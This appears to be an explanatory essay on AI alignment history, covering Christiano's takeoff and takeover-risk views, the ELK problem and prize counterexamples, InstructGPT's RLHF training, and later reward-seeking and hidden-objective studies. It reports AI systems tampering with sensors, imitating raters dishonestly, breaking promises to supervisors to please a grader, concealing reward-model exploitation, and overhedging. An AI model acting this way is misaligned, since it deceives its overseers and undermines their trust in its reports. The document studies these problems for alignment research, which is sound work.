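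Christiano also predicted that AI would speed up AI research well before any catastrophe. This may have begun at Anthropic, where capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thinks AI is probably most of the reason progress is still this fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

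Doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that computing power supplies part of the progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding those improvements, effective labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. She guesses that the increase is about tenfold, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

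The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length and AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. On either explanation, progress sped up and then continued at the faster rate, which fits Christiano's picture better than a jump to a new level would.

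Christiano can therefore point to performance as evidence for his view, since coding assistants went from poor to good over many versions and AI was helping with AI research before it could take over. Yudkowsky can point to economic growth, since he expected output to stay on trend, but so did everyone who thought AI would be of little use. Neither piece of evidence settles their main disagreement, because it concerns a system that nobody has built yet.

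Christiano has become much more worried. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto he saw a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years. He meant that AI systems would run the world and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Days later, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) attributes the change in his views partly to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about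 a month.

A superintelligence that soon would probably fail his 2018 test. After three years of growth at about 3.5%, output would have to rise by some 80% in the fourth year to complete a four-year doubling, all before it first doubled in a single year. Unless the economy took years to respond, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even if every step towards it had been on trend.

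## ELK and InstructGPT, which no issue summarised

In issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah recommended the ELK prize as a way to "test your fit" with one kind of theoretical alignment research, but the newsletter never explained ELK. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates ideas from "Davidad, Rohin, Ramana, and John Maxwell" and describes cases that would break them. Rohin is presumably Shah, so he had probably worked on ELK himself.

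OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, six days after the issue went out. OpenAI trained the model to give answers that people prefer, and ELK concerns what such training produces when people can't tell which answers are true.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It controls a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can see the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does. The AI chooses its actions like this:

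1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge which forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good.

A sequence of actions that keeps thieves out scores well, but so does one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways to fool the sensors.

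If someone tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly. ARC proposes extracting that information with a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't supply the right answers in cases that fool them, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

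Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. What ARC calls the direct translator translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the forecast footage would believe. In every training case the person's belief is true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

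Honest translation may also be hard to compute. In ARC's example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. The direct translator can search those points for the diamond. But a real predictor might divide up the world in ways that have no such simple translation, and imitating a person could then be easier to learn.

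### A proposal and the case that defeats it

ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a coherent situation where that training would produce a dishonest reporter. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal. Christiano and his colleagues set this standard because they feared that methods that work on AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with no time to develop new ones.

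Better labels are one possible remedy. A person could operate the vault, try to fool others who are watching, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitated the watchers would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter that reasoned as well as anyone could with human concepts would do as well on them as an honest one, and would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

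Other proposals look at how the reporter reaches its answers. One of them penalises the reporter for relying on things the predictor works out late:

1. The predictor works out the forecast footage last. What the owner will believe depends on that footage, but whether the diamond is in the room does not.
2. Training therefore charges the reporter for all the computation the predictor needed to produce whatever the reporter reads. It also charges for the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.
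3. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the rip to know what the owner will believe, so it pays more.
4. The breaker replies that this charge rewards any reporter that can stop early. An honest reporter may say "yes" only once it has established that the diamond is in the room. A dishonest one can also say "yes" once it has established that the owner will believe so, which is sometimes quicker.
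5. Now suppose a more skilful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for good, and will steal the real one only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that the owner will never suspect one. The dishonest reporter stops there and says that the diamond is safe.

If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training data, the penalty can favour the reporter it was meant to eliminate.

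### What the prize produced

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The largest prize was well below the advertised maximum of $50,000. The contest ran into February, so readers of issue 171 had longer to enter than Shah had told them.

To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already listed. ARC then described a new way in which each family of winning proposals could fail:

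| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The reporter hides the useful information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
| Require that small changes in the world cause only small changes in the answers | The predictor may store facts as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that describes a very different world |
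| Penalise reading many parts of the predictor | Fewer parts may be enough to settle what a person will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact version may describe only what a person would believe |
| Alter the predictor so that one answer changes, rerun it, and check that the other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and makes up answers that a person would find plausible |
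| Train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors | A new way of predicting may appear partway through, and imitating people may be the easiest way to deal with it |

About half of the winners proposed some way of helping another AI. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches at a high level.

Many of these counterexamples assume that imitating a person is simpler or faster than translating honestly. This is the weakest point in the case that ELK is hard, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued that the assumption could be true but did not measure it in a real model. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The contest therefore showed that it is hard to guarantee an honest reporter, but not that a reporter trained by one of these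 methods would usually be dishonest.

In December 2021 Christiano and his colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. A few years after ARC's report, EleutherAI wrote in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the field still had no surefire way to find out what a model believes.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

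GPT-3 learned to predict how text from the internet continues, which is different from doing what a user asks. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

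*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the judgements used in training, mostly on prompts customers had typed into a test page for OpenAI's models.

- **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
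- **Rankings.** For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and training made answers with high scores more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. Let a be the answer that a contractor preferred for prompt x, b the one ranked lower, and r(x, a) the score of a. Then

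loss = −average of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a contractor will prefer a. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If a scores 2 points more, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points less, the loss rises to 2.13. A contractor's single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to train on.

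In the last step, training maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which had learned only from demonstrations. The constants β and γ set the strength of the second and third terms. The β term penalises drift from the starting model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. OpenAI needed this term because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, and a model trained too hard to maximise the reward model's scores can produce answers that score well without being good.

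The γ term trains the model to keep predicting text z from GPT-3's original training data. Without it, InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests, a decline the researchers call an alignment tax.

### What the training changed

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

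InstructGPT was also more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the answer had to come from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results on toxicity were weaker. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it had no advantage, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. They found no significant improvement in bias. Some alignment tax also remained. Mixing in the original data lifted InstructGPT above GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it still did worse on translation and on two tests of reading comprehension.

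OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models, which customers had been able to try for more than a year, were now the default for developers. According to the post, this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

### When raters cannot see the truth

Christiano worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI before he founded ARC, and he is an author of both papers. The InstructGPT team wanted an honest model, but measuring honesty requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and they had no way to infer its beliefs. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements were correct. A solution to ELK would let researchers compare a model's statements with its beliefs.

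The reward model works much like the human simulator, since it predicts what people will approve of. When contractors can recognise the truth, training with the reward model makes the language model more truthful. Most of the paper's tests cover such cases, because a person can check an answer against the text in the prompt or look up a common misconception. The tests don't show how the same training affects answers that nobody can check. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model trained to say what people believe would say that it is.

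InstructGPT already hedged too much, probably because of its raters. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, followed by a list of possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to reward hedging. This mistake is harmless and easy to see, whereas Yudkowsky's warning to Shah in February 2022 was about a system capable enough to exploit raters' errors deliberately.

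The InstructGPT researchers admitted that their approach did not directly address the problems of AI more capable than people. They argued, reasonably, that several proposals for aligning more capable systems use RLHF as a component, and that work on real models quickly shows which techniques succeed. ARC's method can't provide this feedback because its counterexamples are hypothetical.

More recent experiments have tested whether training makes models seek their graders' approval. A model that seeks approval behaves exactly like one that pursues its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards those aims. Training can't separate the two for the same reason it can't separate ARC's two reporters. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

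They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy of each on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

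This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader against its developers' wishes. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the grader in these documents was automated. The evidence also doesn't show how o3 behaved after safety training. The researchers avoided the problem ARC posed by planting a belief and watching what the model did, partly because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

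Anthropic has also planted a secret in a model. In 2025 its researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. In December they released a replica so that others could try out auditing methods. Because the experimenters know what such a model is hiding, they can check whether a confident auditor is right. They couldn't do this in ARC's vault, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

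### Whether Shah left InstructGPT out on purpose

In his 2021 retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter, Shah advised readers not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work. He chose items partly by how useful it would be for other alignment researchers to know about them. He wrote that incremental progress on a known problem "like learning from human feedback" could be very important and still not be worth telling them about. InstructGPT seems to fit this description, since its paper presents it as a direct application of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks.

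But Shah wrote the remark about nine months before InstructGPT came out, to illustrate how he chose items. During the newsletter's long gap he was not choosing between papers. The most closely related notice in issue 172 announced a $250,000 prize for finding tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. Shah recommended it partly because such tasks show how predicting the next word differs from what people want.

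Issue 173 was his only real opportunity to include InstructGPT, and he picked five papers from DeepMind, where he worked. The highlights were Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. The others covered the social risks of language models, agents that learn by following an expert, and a model that looks up related text in a database. The Gopher paper dated from December 2021, so InstructGPT was not too old to include.

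InstructGPT would have been a useful comparison with Gopher. Shah reported that raters had no preference between a Gopher only prompted to hold a conversation and one fine-tuned on dialogue. OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a prompted GPT-3, which suggests that training on people's rankings improves a model in ways that training on more dialogue does not.

Shah may have left out InstructGPT because he thought it too incremental, or because he wanted an issue about DeepMind's work. The omission is poor evidence of his opinion of the paper, because he also left out ELK, which he had wanted to summarise.
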